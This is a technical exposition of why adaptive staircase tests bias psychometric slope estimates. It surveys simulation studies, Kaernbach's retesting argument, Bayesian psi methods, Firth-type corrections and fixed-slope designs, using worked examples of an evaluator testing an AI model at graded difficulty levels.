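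The correction therefore has to account for the step size. With 1-dB steps, a measured slope of 2 should be halved, corrected with the formula, and doubled again, which gives 1.14. Applying the formula directly would give 1.63. Researchers later disputed whether any fixed factor can correct adaptive data.

### Comparing adaptive and fixed designs

Leek and colleagues did not simulate a fixed design, so they could not separate the effect of adaptive testing from that of having few trials. *On measuring psychometric functions* (Dai, 1995) compared staircases with a fixed design using simulated observers. With 120 trials or fewer, staircase slopes were systematically too steep, particularly when the steps were small, and the fixed design was less biased. With 300 trials or more, the fixed design had no clear advantage.

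In the full article later that year, which also included human observers, Dai still preferred the adaptive design. It gave equally accurate curves unless the levels were close together, needed no preliminary experiment, and moved the trials to the right range if the success curve changed during the test. These are good reasons to use it when an experimenter can run several hundred trials, but a short test still has the slope bias.

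In *Fitting the psychometric function*, Treutwein and Strasburger (1999) found the same pattern in even shorter tests. Their program estimated the threshold, spread, guess rate and lapse rate together, with prior distributions that kept all four within plausible limits and ruled out infinite slopes.

The simulated tests used Kesten's shrinking steps and stopped when the threshold estimate reached a set precision. On average, this took 18.2 trials for yes-or-no tasks and 63.1 for two-choice questions. In 200 simulated tests of each kind, the estimates of the threshold, guess rate and lapse rate showed no systematic error. The estimated spread was clearly too small for both kinds, so the estimated slopes were too steep.

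Treutwein and Strasburger had expected the slope estimates to be imprecise, since trials at the threshold provide no information about the slope. That explains the scatter in the estimates, but they wrote that they had "no explanation" for why steep curves were more common.

They considered whether the cause might be estimating four parameters at once, choosing levels adaptively or using maximum likelihood. They could not decide, but they thought earlier studies pointed to the adaptive choice or to maximum likelihood. Leek and colleagues estimated only a threshold and a slope and still found the bias, which counts against blaming the four-parameter fit.

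Misjudged lapses are also an unlikely cause. Treutwein and Strasburger had tested their program on a fixed design with one trial at each of 100 levels. When the simulated observers lapsed more often than the prior distribution allowed for, the program underestimated the lapse rate and made the slopes too shallow, the opposite of the error in the adaptive tests.

The fixed-design simulations also give some reason to doubt that the fitting method alone was responsible. Across 891 combinations of true parameter values, some average errors in the spread were positive and others negative. For true spreads of 5, 10 and 20 levels, most average errors were within 2 levels. The comparison is imperfect because the fixed tests had more trials than the average adaptive test, but Dai's results also suggest that the adaptive design contributed.

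An adaptive design might distort the slope by concentrating trials near the threshold, or by using earlier answers to place later trials. None of these simulations varied one without the other.

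## Kaernbach's explanation of the slope bias, 2001

In 2001 Kaernbach separated the two possible causes of the slope bias. He concluded that using earlier answers to place later trials causes the bias, and that concentrating trials near the threshold does not.

### The size of the bias

Kaernbach simulated 10,000 one-up one-down tracks for each combination of step size and track length, with 10 to 100 trials per track. He made the conditions favourable by starting every track exactly at the threshold, simulating observers who never guessed or lapsed, and fitting the same cumulative normal curve that had generated the answers. The steps were a quarter or an eighth of the distance between the 20% and 80% points on the curve, the largest and smallest sizes that an earlier study had recommended. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, those steps are about 0.7 and 0.35 levels.

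Some of the fitted slopes were infinite, so Kaernbach reported medians instead of averages. The median slope was too steep in every condition. With 30 trials and the larger step, it was 39% too steep. After 100 trials, it was still about 10% too steep with the larger step and 20% with the smaller one.

The median understates the problem because very steep estimates are common. With the smaller step, a quarter of the 50-trial tracks gave slope estimates more than twice the true value. An evaluator using one of those tracks would estimate the distance between the 50% and 80% thresholds at less than half its true value.

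When Kaernbach gave the fitting program the true threshold and let it estimate only the slope, the bias in the 30-trial tracks fell from 39% to 9%. Real experimenters cannot do this because they do not know the threshold, and the bias fell because of a second error in the opposite direction. Some tracks happen to stay on one side of the threshold. The fitted curve must still pass through 50% at the true threshold, which is often outside the range those tracks tested, so it has to be very shallow to fit their answers. Simulations that fix the threshold at its true value therefore understate the slope bias.

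### Other fits and other step rules

The fitted formula might have caused the bias, so Kaernbach repeated the analysis without one. He took the success rate at each level, merging levels where necessary as in isotonic regression. For levels a track never reached, he used the rate at the nearest tested level. He also replaced random simulation with exact calculation. For tracks of up to 30 trials, he worked through every possible sequence of answers, more than a billion for 30 trials, and weighted each by its probability.

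The bias remained. The table gives the results for 10-trial tracks with the larger step. The figures for the easier levels follow from the symmetry of the curve and the rule.

| Level tested | True success rate | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps easier than the threshold | 80% | 92% |
| One step easier | 67% | 77% |
| One step harder | 33% | 23% |
| Two steps harder | 20% | 8% |

The average estimated curve was about 1.6 times as steep as the true one between the two levels next to the threshold. The bias shrank as the tracks got longer. Beyond 10 trials it was smaller than with the fitted normal curve, a difference Kaernbach could not explain.

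The bias was worse when the steps shrank during a track. Kaernbach applied the same exact calculation to stochastic approximation, with an average step size equal to the larger fixed step. In the 30-trial tracks, the step fell from about 1.65 times the distance between the threshold and the 80% point to about 0.2 times that distance. The average estimated curve was almost exactly twice as steep as the true one at all three track lengths he tried (10, 20 and 30 trials).

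Kaernbach's explanation was that a staircase with fixed steps keeps returning to levels far from the threshold, while a track with shrinking steps stops doing so. The amount of information each trial gives about the slope supports this explanation. That amount is roughly proportional to the squared distance between the trial's level and the threshold. Under stochastic approximation, the squared distance shrinks on average in proportion to 1/n, where n is the trial number, so the total information grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials. Going from 30 trials to 300 adds about as much information about the slope as going from 3 to 30.

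At Stanley Klein's suggestion, Kaernbach also tried the Spearman–Kärber method, which does not use maximum likelihood. It treats each drop in the success rate between neighbouring levels as a share of a distribution, and uses that distribution's standard deviation as the curve's spread. In the ten-trial track from the first section, the success rate drops by 25 points between levels 2 and 3 and by 75 points between levels 3 and 4. If each drop sits midway between its two levels, the standard deviation is 0.43 levels. The true logistic curve has a standard deviation of 1.81 levels, so the method makes the curve about four times too steep, but it gives a finite answer where maximum likelihood gave none.

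Simulations of fixed designs had mostly favoured the Spearman–Kärber method over probit analysis, but it did worse than maximum likelihood on 10,000 staircase tracks of 30 trials. Its median estimate implied a slope 1.67 times the true slope, compared with 1.38 times for maximum likelihood. Kaernbach suggested that the method did worse because it gives every level the same weight. Maximum likelihood gives less weight to the outermost levels, which have few trials and contribute most to the bias.

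### Two trials at every level

Kaernbach used an idea from Andreas Möltner to separate the placement of trials from the analysis of answers. The evaluator runs two trials at each level the staircase selects. She uses the first answer only to choose the next level and the second only for the analysis.

The recorded trials are as concentrated around the threshold as those of an ordinary staircase. But at any given level, the second, recorded answer is a success with the true probability for that level, regardless of how the track got there or where it goes next. If the concentration caused the bias, the recorded answers would still give curves that are too steep.

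One step harder than the threshold, the true success rate is 33%. The average estimate from tracks of length 10 lay between 30% and 36%, whereas the ordinary staircase had given 23%.

The estimate is a range because many short tracks never reach the outer levels, so the evaluator has to assume success rates there. For a level harder than any she tested, she can assume either the success rate at the hardest tested level or zero. The true curve lay between the curves these two assumptions produced, and longer tracks brought those curves closer together. Concentrated testing therefore makes the ends of the curve uncertain but doesn't bias the estimates in one direction.

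This control is convincing for success rates, but a slope fitted to unbiased success rates can still be biased. Suppose an evaluator sets 15 tasks at level 2 of the example curve and 15 at level 4, regardless of the answers. Her success rates are correct on average. In about 2% of such tests, one of the rates will be 0% or 100% and the fitted slope will be infinite. In the rest, the average slope is 1.08 when the true slope is 1, because an error that makes a rate too extreme steepens the curve more than an equal error in the other direction flattens it. Levitt's warning about fixed designs refers to biases of this kind. The bias in this example is much smaller than the 39% that Kaernbach found in staircases of the same length, so dependence between trials is probably the main cause of the staircase bias. However, the double-trial method would not necessarily remove all the bias from a fitted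 slope.

The method also costs half the trials. An evaluator with 30 attempts would have only 15 answers from which to estimate the slope.

### Why the outermost levels mislead

The ten-trial track shows how a staircase produces extreme success rates. The model failed all three trials at level 4, the hardest level the track reached. This was almost inevitable under a one-up one-down rule, because a success at level 4 would have moved the next trial to level 5, and level 4 would no longer have been the hardest level tested. The only exceptions are a success on the last trial and a track that reaches the end of the scale.

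By the same logic, the easiest level tested will normally have a success rate of 100%. So if a track stays within three neighbouring levels, the answers are all successes at the easiest, all failures at the hardest and mixed in between, which makes the maximum likelihood slope infinite. The ten-trial track followed this pattern, apart from its first trial at level 1.

This may also explain why small steps increase the bias. They keep the track closer to the threshold, so the levels with rates of 0% and 100% are closer together and the curve between them looks steeper.

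In the double-trial control, the recorded answer at the hardest level tested can be a success without moving the track to a harder level. The two assumptions about untested levels therefore gave different results for the control, but nearly identical results for the ordinary staircase, because its success rate at the hardest level tested was almost always zero.

### Retesting after a success

Kaernbach used an example with a single level to explain the bias at levels a track does reach. Suppose the model succeeds at that level with probability p. A single trial gives an estimate of 1 or 0, and these estimates average p over many repetitions. Estimates from two trials also average p, provided the evaluator always runs both.

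Now suppose she runs the second trial only if the first was a success. There are three possible results:

| Result | Probability | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | p² | 1 |
| Success, failure | p(1 − p) | 0.5 |
| Failure | 1 − p | 0 |

The average estimate is p² + p(1 − p)/2, which is p(1 − p)/2 below the true success rate p. If p is 0.6, the average is 0.48. Kaernbach compared this to a teacher who gives a second test only to students who passed the first. Those students risk losing their good result, while the students who failed get no chance to improve theirs. If the teacher instead retested only those who failed, the average would be 0.72.

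An adaptive test is usually less one-sided. Let r+ be the probability of a retest after a success and r− the probability after a failure. After a success, a retest lowers the average estimate from 1 to (1 + p)/2, a loss of (1 − p)/2. After a failure, it raises the average from 0 to p/2. Successes occur with probability p and failures with probability 1 − p, so

average estimate = p − (r+ − r−) · p(1 − p)/2

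The estimate is too low if a retest is more likely after a success, too high if it is more likely after a failure, and correct if the two probabilities are equal.

On a staircase, the probability of returning to a level after a success (r+) differs from the probability after a failure (r−) everywhere except at the threshold. Suppose the track first reaches level 4 of the example curve with three trials left, including the one at level 4. If the model succeeds, the next task is at level 5, and the track returns to level 4 if the model fails there, which has probability 0.88. If the model fails at level 4, the next task is at level 3, and the track returns if the model succeeds there, which has probability 0.5. With r+ = 0.88 and r− = 0.5, the average estimate of the success rate at level 4 is 0.23, although the true rate is 0.27.

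At level 2 the imbalance is reversed. A failure sends the track to level 1, from which it will probably return immediately, while a success sends it to level 3, the threshold, where it may go either way. The average estimate is 0.77 instead of 0.73. At level 3 the track returns with probability 0.73 after either answer, so there is no bias. The estimated curve is therefore too high on the easy side, too low on the hard side and correct at the threshold. This fits the earlier finding that adaptive tests bias slopes but hardly affect 50% thresholds.

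With more trials left, the track becomes more likely to return to the level after either answer, and the difference between the two probabilities shrinks. But the formula covers at most one retest. In a 10-trial track that starts at the threshold, a level two steps away can be tested up to four times, which allows 30 sequences of answers at that level. Kaernbach's exact calculations include all of these sequences, but he gave no simple formula for them.

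### Levels the track never reaches

A different bias arises when the result at one level determines whether the track tests its neighbour. Suppose an evaluator runs only two trials and starts at level 3 of the example curve. She tests level 4 only if the model succeeds at level 3. If it fails, her estimate for level 3 is zero, and since success cannot become more likely on harder tasks, her estimate for level 4 must also be zero.

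She therefore records a success rate above zero at level 4 only if the model succeeds at both levels 3 and 4. Her average estimate for level 4 is the product of the true success rates at those levels, 0.5 × 0.27, or about 0.13, which is half the true value. Her average estimate for level 2 is 0.87 instead of 0.73, because she assumes certain success there whenever the model succeeds at level 3. Between levels 2 and 4, her average curve is 1.6 times as steep as the true curve.

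Assuming a particular formula for the curve does not avoid this. The logistic and cumulative normal curves also fall steadily with difficulty, and their prescribed shape further restricts the values at untested levels.

The starting level determines which side of the curve the bias affects. If a track starts far on the easy side, the evaluator tests all the easier levels on the way to the threshold, whatever happens later. Only the harder levels then need a success at the neighbouring level before they are tested. If the evaluator uses large steps at the start and smaller ones later, the track skips some of the easier levels on the way up, and the bias can affect both sides again.

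Kaernbach tried to isolate the slope bias caused by retesting by repeating the calculation without merging levels or making assumptions about untested ones. The remaining bias was 40% of the original with 10 trials, 55% with 20 and 63% with 30. The trend makes sense, since longer tracks leave fewer levels untested. But the calculation had to skip every track that never reached the level being measured, and on the hard side those are the tracks with the poorest results at neighbouring levels. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide. Kaernbach also regarded the two mechanisms as aspects of a single cause, the dependence of later trials on earlier answers.

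### Is the information used up?

Kaernbach argued that the information in adaptive data lies in the placement of the trials. In his view, once the experimenter has averaged the levels to get a threshold, the data are "wrung out", and even maximum likelihood cannot extract anything more from them.

This claim is too strong. In a one-up one-down track, the evaluator can work out every answer except the last from the order of the levels, because each move to a harder level follows a success and each move to an easier one follows a failure. Averaging the levels discards most of this information, including how widely they vary, which depends on the slope. In the long run, their standard deviation is 1.04 on the example curve and 0.86 on a curve twice as steep.

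In Kaernbach's fixed-step simulations, the bias shrinks as trials accumulate, which could not happen if the answers held no information about the slope. Kristensen and colleagues later found that slopes estimated from long staircases approach the true value, which also suggests that the answers hold this information.

He also doubted that an experimenter could correct a slope by multiplying it by a fixed factor, as Leek and colleagues had proposed for longer tracks. His argument uses the example of the evaluator who retests only after a success. Suppose she may assign any estimate to each of the three results, and wants her estimates to average p. If p is zero, she will see only failures, so a failure must count as 0. After a first success, the other two estimates must average 1 however likely a second success is, so both must be 1. She would then have to estimate a success rate of 100% even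 after one success and one failure, which amounts to ignoring the second trial.

The proof is correct, but it only rules out estimates that are exactly unbiased for every success rate p. A correction may still make the bias small over the range an experimenter is likely to meet. Removing the bias can also increase the typical error. When p is 0.6, the usual estimate has a root mean squared error of 0.45, against 0.49 for the unbiased estimate that ignores the second trial. When p is 0.9, the unbiased estimate is slightly better, at 0.30 against 0.32.

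Medical statisticians face a similar problem. When a drug trial stops early because the drug appears to work very well, the estimated effect is, on average, too large. Kristensen and colleagues note that researchers have proposed several adjusted estimators for such trials, including one by Whitehead in 1986, but that small-sample corrections remain uncommon in psychophysics.

Kaernbach's practical objection to correction factors is stronger. He warned that a factor may work for some curves and step sizes and fail for others. In his simulations, dividing the slopes estimated after 100 trials by 1.1 would make the median about right for the larger step but leave it 9% too steep for the smaller one. Knowing the step size in levels is not enough to choose a factor, because the right factor depends on the step size relative to the curve's spread, which the experimenter is trying to measure.

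The published constants can be used to estimate roughly how much harm a wrong correction does. Suppose an experimenter runs a 50-trial, two-choice test at the 71% target but corrects the slope with the constants that Leek and colleagues gave for four choices. If the true slope is 1, the average measured slope is 1.45, and the wrong correction reduces it to 1.11. If the true slope is 0.5, the correction changes the estimate from 83% too steep to 32% too steep. If it is 2, the estimate goes from 14% too steep to 6% too shallow. The wrong constants still remove more than half of the error in all three cases. The test covers only this kind of mistake, because all the constants come from simulations with the same type of curve and the same 2-dB steps.

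However, a correction cannot make an individual slope more precise. Leek and colleagues point out that raising the measured slope to the power b also multiplies the scatter of its logarithm by b. With 50 trials and two choices, b is 1.52, so if two tracks from the same listener have measured slopes that differ by a factor of 1.5, their corrected slopes will differ by a factor of 1.85.

Despite the bias, Kaernbach outlined an adaptive procedure for measuring slope that adjusts two difficulty levels at once. Other researchers kept trying to get usable slopes from ordinary staircases. Chaudhuri and Merfeld (2012), in *Signal detection theory and vestibular perception*, confirmed the bias in simulations and looked for ways to estimate the curve without the bias.

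## Procedures and fits built to recover the slope, 1997 to 2020

An evaluator who wants to estimate the slope from a short adaptive test can choose tasks that give more information about the slope, or correct the fit afterwards. If neither is practical, she can assume a slope and estimate only the threshold.

### Testing at two levels

Levitt suggested in 1971 that experimenters alternate between two staircases with different targets and work out the slope from the distance between the levels where they settle. Kaernbach described a version with weighted steps. One staircase moves one step harder after a success and two steps easier after a failure, so it settles where the success rate is 67%. The other swaps the two step sizes and settles at 33%. On a logistic curve with slope b, these points are 1.39/b levels apart, so the evaluator divides 1.39 by the measured distance to get the slope.

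This assumes that each track's average level matches its target. On the example curve, with steps of one and two levels and a scale long enough for both tracks, the random-walk calculation gives averages 1.93 levels apart instead of 1.39. Each track strays further on the side away from the threshold, where the curve is flatter, and this produces the same kind of lasting offset that García-Pérez found. The estimated slope is therefore 0.72, too shallow rather than too steep.

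The two targets are also too close to the threshold to measure the slope efficiently. Even without any bias, an evaluator who divided her trials equally between the 67% and 33% points would need about 234 trials for a standard error of 20% in the slope. She would need about 57 at success rates of 92% and 8%, which are the most informative for the slope of a logistic curve. But tests that far from the threshold are more sensitive to lapses. If the model also fails 2% of tasks by accident, its failure rate at the easier point rises from 8% to 10%, and the curve looks shallower.

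An early lapse distorts the slope estimate more when the staircases are short. If each staircase has 15 trials and the model fails by accident near the start of the one aimed at 67%, that staircase moves two steps easier instead of one step harder. Its average difficulty falls by about a third of a level, and the estimated slope falls from 0.72 to about 0.6.

Kaernbach also proposed setting tasks in pairs, one easier and one harder, and adjusting both difficulty levels after each pair. The midpoint of the two levels estimates the threshold, and the distance between them estimates the spread.

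| Easier task | Harder task | Adjustment | Probability at the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | Both levels one step harder | 2/9 |
| Failure | Failure | Both levels one step easier | 2/9 |
| Success | Failure | Levels two small steps closer together | 4/9 |
| Failure | Success | Levels eight small steps further apart | 1/9 |

The targets are again success rates of 67% and 33%. At those rates, the model is four times as likely to pass only the easier task as to pass only the harder one. The adjustment for passing only the harder task is four times as large as the one for passing only the easier task, so the adjustments balance on average and the distance between the tasks settles.

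Kaernbach offered this procedure as an illustration and did not simulate it. It would probably do badly with 30 attempts, or 15 pairs. The levels move apart only when the model passes the harder task and fails the easier one. At the target levels, this would happen fewer than twice per test on average, and in about one test in six it would not happen at all. A lapse on the easier task can also produce this result, and the procedure would then need about nine pairs to bring the levels back together.

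### The psi method

Bayesian methods estimate the slope during the test and use that estimate to choose the next task. King-Smith and Rose published one in 1997, in *Principles of an adaptive method for measuring the slope of the psychometric function*. Kontsevich and Tyler published another, the psi method, in 1999, in *Bayesian adaptive estimation of psychometric slope and threshold*. Both methods assign a probability to each combination of threshold and slope on a grid. Kaernbach noted that such methods tend to place their trials in two separate groups of levels, whereas a staircase concentrates them around a single level.

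Suppose the evaluator's grid contains thresholds of 2, 3 and 4 and slopes of 0.5 and 2, which makes six candidate curves. A real grid is much finer. If she has no reason to prefer any curve, each starts with a probability w of 1/6. For every level she might test next, the psi method first predicts the chance of success by averaging over the curves:

P(d) = Σ w · p(d)

It then works out what the probability of each curve would become after either answer:

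after a success: w · p(d) / P(d)

after a failure: w · (1 − p(d)) / (1 − P(d))

For example, a success at level 3 would raise the probability of the steep curve with a threshold of 4 from 17% to 29%. It would lower the probability of the steep curve with a threshold of 2 from 17% to 4%.

The method measures uncertainty by the entropy, −Σ w · log₂ w. Entropy is highest when all the curves are equally likely and zero when one is certain. For six equally likely curves, it is 2.58 bits. For each level, the method calculates the entropy that would follow a success and a failure, then averages the two, weighted by the predicted chance of each answer. It selects the level with the lowest expected entropy. After the model answers, the method updates the probabilities and repeats the calculation.

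| Level | Expected fall in entropy, first task (bits) | Expected fall after a success at level 3 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.110 | 0.128 |
| 2 | 0.136 | 0.147 |
| 3 | 0.172 | 0.139 |
| 4 | 0.136 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.110 | 0.087 |

The first task is therefore at level 3. If the model succeeds, the second task is at level 2, although a staircase would have moved to level 4. After the success, the two curves with a threshold of 4 together have half the total probability. Both predict a 50% success rate at level 4, so a task there could not distinguish them. At level 2, the steep curve predicts 98% and the shallow one predicts 73%.

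The final estimates are the averages of the thresholds and slopes in the grid, weighted by their probabilities. After the one success at level 3, the estimated threshold is 3.34. The estimated slope is still 1.25, the average of the two slopes in the grid, because an answer in the middle of a symmetrical grid gives no information about the slope.

Kontsevich and Tyler simulated two-choice tests and found that the psi method needed fewer than 30 trials to estimate the threshold to within 2 dB, or about 23%, but about 300 to estimate the slope with the same precision. Even with well-chosen tasks, then, 30 attempts are too few to estimate a slope that precisely, at least on two-choice questions.

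The estimates also depend on the evaluator's starting probabilities. If these match the population of models she is testing, the errors average out to zero across that population, even though the method chose the tasks adaptively. But a short test pulls each model's estimated slope towards the middle of the starting distribution, so differences in slope between models look smaller than they are.

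### Lapses in Bayesian tests

If the candidate curves don't include a lapse rate, one early accidental failure can badly distort the psi method's estimates. If the model accidentally fails an easy level 1 task at the start of the six-curve test, the estimated slope drops from 1.25 to 0.72. The failure is 153 times as probable under the shallow curve with a threshold of 2 as under the steep curve with a threshold of 4. If the steep curve is the true one, the model needs six successes at level 3 to make the two curves equally likely again. Including a 2% lapse rate in every curve reduces the ratio to 17, and four successes are then enough.

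For a given set of tasks and answers, the final probabilities do not depend on when the lapse occurred. However, an early lapse affects which tasks come next, so some later trials go to the wrong levels, but it also leaves more trials to correct the mistake.

The evaluator can also estimate the lapse rate by adding it to the grid. Acerbi's software package *psybayes* extends the psi method in this way. But if the method selects tasks to reduce uncertainty about every parameter in the grid, it may use up trials on very easy tasks just to measure the lapse rate.

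Prins's psi-marginal method of 2013 avoids this by summing the probabilities over the lapse rates before calculating the entropy. It then tests easy tasks only when knowing more about lapses would help estimate the threshold or slope. The experimenter can estimate any of the curve's four parameters, average over it as a nuisance, or fix it, according to the Palamedes Toolbox page *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method*. Tanner, Hill and colleagues (2005) had already reported that including nuisance parameters in a Bayesian adaptive method reduced bias in its estimates. Their method could also choose tasks in blocks without losing accuracy if the test was long enough, which would suit an evaluator who runs several attempts at once.

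Chopin and colleagues compared these methods and found that psi-marginal estimated thresholds about as precisely with 60 trials as the original psi method did with 120. Each method estimated at most two parameters of a steadily falling curve, so the gain probably came from treating the slope as a nuisance parameter. This helps an evaluator who wants only the threshold, but it doesn't improve the slope estimate.

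### Correcting the fit

Chaudhuri and Merfeld changed the fit but not how tasks were chosen. Statisticians already had a formula for the largest part of the small-sample bias in maximum likelihood estimates, the part that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Chaudhuri and Merfeld calculated this term in each round of fitting and subtracted it. They got the same results by solving modified equations that the statistician David Firth had published in 1993.

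For a logistic curve, Firth's correction amounts to a penalty on the likelihood. The evaluator chooses the curve that maximises

likelihood × √(Σv · Σvx² − (Σvx)²)

Here x is the level of each trial and v is p(1 − p), calculated from the candidate curve. The square root measures how much information the tasks would provide about the curve if the candidate were correct. On a nearly vertical curve, success or failure is almost certain at every level except perhaps one at the drop. A single level cannot determine both a threshold and a slope, so the square root approaches zero as the curve gets steeper.

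This gives a finite slope for the ten-trial track, where ordinary maximum likelihood gave none. As the slope increases from 2.5 to 10, the likelihood rises from 0.058 to 0.105, but the square root falls from 0.72 to 0.018. Their product is largest at a slope of about 2.5 and a threshold of 3.3. The estimated slope is still much too steep, since the true value is 1, but the evaluator can use it.

Chaudhuri and Merfeld mostly fitted cumulative normal curves, for which the correction does not reduce to this simple penalty. They simulated people judging whether they had moved left or right, with 10,000 tests for each condition. The table shows the average estimated spread, where the true spread was 1, for a staircase that made the movements smaller after three correct answers. In the last two columns, the simulated person was also biased towards one direction, which shifted the midpoint of the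 curve by half a spread.

| Trials | Ordinary fit | Corrected fit | Ordinary fit, shifted midpoint | Corrected fit, shifted midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.86 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The correction did not make the estimates noticeably more scattered. With 50 trials, their standard deviation rose from 0.26 to 0.27. With the shifted midpoint, the standard deviation fell from 0.33 to 0.27. The correction worked about as well when Chaudhuri and Merfeld changed the starting level, the stopping rule or the formula for the curve.

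With only 25 trials, the corrected spread was 8% too wide, so Chaudhuri and Merfeld multiplied it by 0.925, a factor they had found by simulation. This removed the average error and left a standard deviation of 0.39. Multiplying the spread from the ordinary fit by 1.38 also removed its average error, but left a standard deviation of 0.63. The right factor depends on the staircase and the number of trials, so an experimenter who changes either has to run new simulations.

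The slope is the reciprocal of the spread, so it can be biased even when the spread is not. With an average spread of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 0.27, the average slope is roughly 7% too steep, because underestimating the spread changes its reciprocal more than overestimating it by the same amount. Converting a 50% threshold into an 80% threshold, however, depends on the spread rather than the slope.

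It is unclear why the correction works on staircase data. The formula was not designed for the dependence between trials that Kaernbach had identified, and Chaudhuri and Merfeld acknowledged that its success "could simply be coincidental", though they thought the consistent results made this unlikely. The correction failed when they applied it directly to the threshold and spread, so they had to correct the two coefficients of the fitted equation first and then convert them to a threshold and spread. On a fixed design with 50 trials, the ordinary fit gave the right spread on average, and the correction made it 6% too wide.

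The simulated task was also unusually favourable for estimating a slope. The curve showed how often people answered "left" for movements in either direction, so the staircase placed trials on both sides of the curve's midpoint, near the 79% and 21% points. A one-up one-down staircase on a difficulty scale places most of its trials closer to the threshold. Chaudhuri and Merfeld did not simulate that design, which may need a larger correction.

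They did not model lapses, and the correction does not protect against them. Suppose the ten-trial track had begun with an extra task at level 1, which the model failed by accident. Ordinary maximum likelihood would then give a slope of 0.9, and the penalised fit would give about 0.7 instead of 2.5. The penalty favours shallower curves, so it adds to the flattening from the lapse.

### Fixing the slope in advance

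An evaluator who can run only 20 or 30 trials and needs only one threshold can assume a slope. Serrano-Pedraza, Vancleef and colleagues (2020) studied which slope to assume in *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*. They were developing a test of stereo vision for young children, who cannot sit through hundreds of trials. The test measures the smallest disparity, or difference between the images in the two eyes, that a person can use to see depth.

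They first measured success curves for 260 adults and children, using staircases of 80 to 120 trials with two or four choices, and kept the 215 fits that met their quality criteria. They expressed the steepness of each curve as a width, the range of disparities over which 95% of the change in success rate occurs. They put disparity on a logarithmic scale, so a width of 1 means a tenfold range. The average widths in the three experiments were between 1.0 and 1.3, but individual widths ranged from 0.03 to 3.5, so no single assumed slope could be right for everyone.

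Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues then simulated 30-trial tests with ZEST, a variant of QUEST that uses the average of the threshold distribution instead of its peak. Assuming too steep a curve generally biased the threshold more than assuming a curve that was too shallow by a similar amount. The direction of the bias depended on the task. For the 75% threshold, assuming too steep a curve made the estimate too easy on two-choice questions and too hard on four-choice questions. Assuming a very shallow curve also biased the estimates and made them less reliable.

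To find the best compromise, they tried 19 assumed widths on simulated participants with the thresholds, widths and lapse rates they had measured. The best assumed widths lay between the 60th and 80th percentiles of the measured widths. They recommended a width of about 1.7 for two-choice questions and 1.5 for four-choice questions, both wider than average.

With this setting, ZEST estimated thresholds almost without bias after 20 to 30 trials on four-choice questions. Psi methods with a uniform prior over slopes overestimated the disparity threshold by a factor of 1.38 to 1.45. Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison favoured ZEST, because they had chosen its slope using the same participants they then simulated. For tests of more than 100 trials with an unknown range of slopes, they considered psi-marginal a very good choice. By 200 trials, threshold bias was negligible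 for all methods.

The measured widths may be too narrow, because they came from maximum likelihood fits to adaptive staircases. Random error also makes them vary more than the true widths do. The 60th to 80th percentiles of the measured widths may therefore differ from those of the true widths. To use this rule, an evaluator of AI models would need good slope estimates from earlier models, which would require long tests.

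The terminology can also cause mistakes. Chopin and colleagues set a "slope" of 2 for ZEST. They cited the 2020 study as finding that the average slope was 1 and that it was better to overestimate the slope. In that study, the average of 1 is a width, and the advice is to overestimate the width, which means underestimating the slope.

Fixing the slope avoids slope bias only because the test no longer measures the slope. A fixed slope that gives good thresholds may still be wrong for converting one threshold into another. The recommended width for two-choice questions is 1.7 times the average measured width, so an evaluator who used it to convert a 75% threshold to a 90% threshold would overstate the distance between them by 70% for a test-taker of average width.

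Lapses still affect the estimated threshold when the slope is fixed. Suppose the evaluator correctly assumes a slope of 1 but makes no allowance for lapses, and the model accidentally fails its first task, which is two levels easier than its threshold. If she then sets four tasks exactly at the threshold and the model passes two, her maximum likelihood estimate is 0.81 levels too low. If she instead sets 20 such tasks and the model passes ten, the estimate is 0.17 levels too low. In a real adaptive test, the first error would also make the next tasks too easy. Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues built lapse rates of 2% and 3% into their assumed curves, slightly above the averages they had measured, because earlier simulations had found that a generous allowance reduces both bias and random error.

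## A general formula for the bias, 2015 to 2022

Kaernbach's formula for the effect of retesting covered at most one retest. Statisticians studying clinical trials found a more general formula that holds for any number of trials and almost any adaptive rule. Bowden and Trippa (2015), in *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials*, derived it for clinical trials that assign more patients to whichever treatment seems to be working. Flournoy and Oron (2019), in *Bias induced by adaptive dose-finding designs*, gave a formula for dose-finding studies, and Kristensen and colleagues adapted Bowden and Trippa's argument to success curves.

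### Deriving the formula

At a given difficulty level, the model has a true success rate p. The test places N trials there, the model succeeds on M of them, and the observed success rate is R = M/N. In a fixed design, the evaluator knows N in advance and R equals p on average, but in an adaptive design N depends on the model's answers.

Each trial at this level succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it. Every trial therefore adds p to the expected number of successes. Writing E for the average over many repetitions of the test,

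E[M] = p · E[N]

Since M equals R · N, the average of R · N is also p · E[N]. The covariance of R and N is positive if high observed rates tend to occur with many trials, and negative if they tend to occur with few. Its definition is

Cov(R, N) = E[R · N] − E[R] · E[N]

Replacing E[R · N] with p · E[N] and rearranging gives

E[R] − p = −Cov(R, N) / E[N]

The left side is the bias. It is zero if the observed rate does not influence the number of trials, and it shrinks as the expected number of trials grows. R is undefined for a track that never reaches the level, but the formula still holds when the averages cover only the tracks that do reach it, because the other tracks add nothing to M or N.

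On a staircase, the covariance is negative at easy levels. As in Kaernbach's retest argument, the track is more likely to return to an easy level after a failure than after a success, so high observed rates occur with few trials and the average rate is too high. At hard levels, the covariance is positive and the average rate is too low. Near the threshold, the covariance is close to zero, so there is hardly any bias.

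This pattern makes the success curve look too steep. Kristensen and colleagues acknowledge that the last step is heuristic, because the formula describes the success rate at each level, not the slope of a fitted curve.

### Four trials on the five-level scale

Readers can check the formula by hand on a very short test. The model's success rates at levels 1 to 5 are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the evaluator runs four trials of a one-up one-down staircase, starting at level 3. The table lists every track that reaches level 4.

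| Answers | Levels tested | Probability | Trials at level 4 | Observed rate at level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, S, S, either | 3, 4, 5, 5 | 0.0150 | 1 | 1 |
| S, S, F, S | 3, 4, 5, 4 | 0.0405 | 2 | 1 |
| S, S, F, F | 3, 4, 5, 4 | 0.0945 | 2 | 0.5 |
| S, F, S, S | 3, 4, 3, 4 | 0.0525 | 2 | 0.5 |
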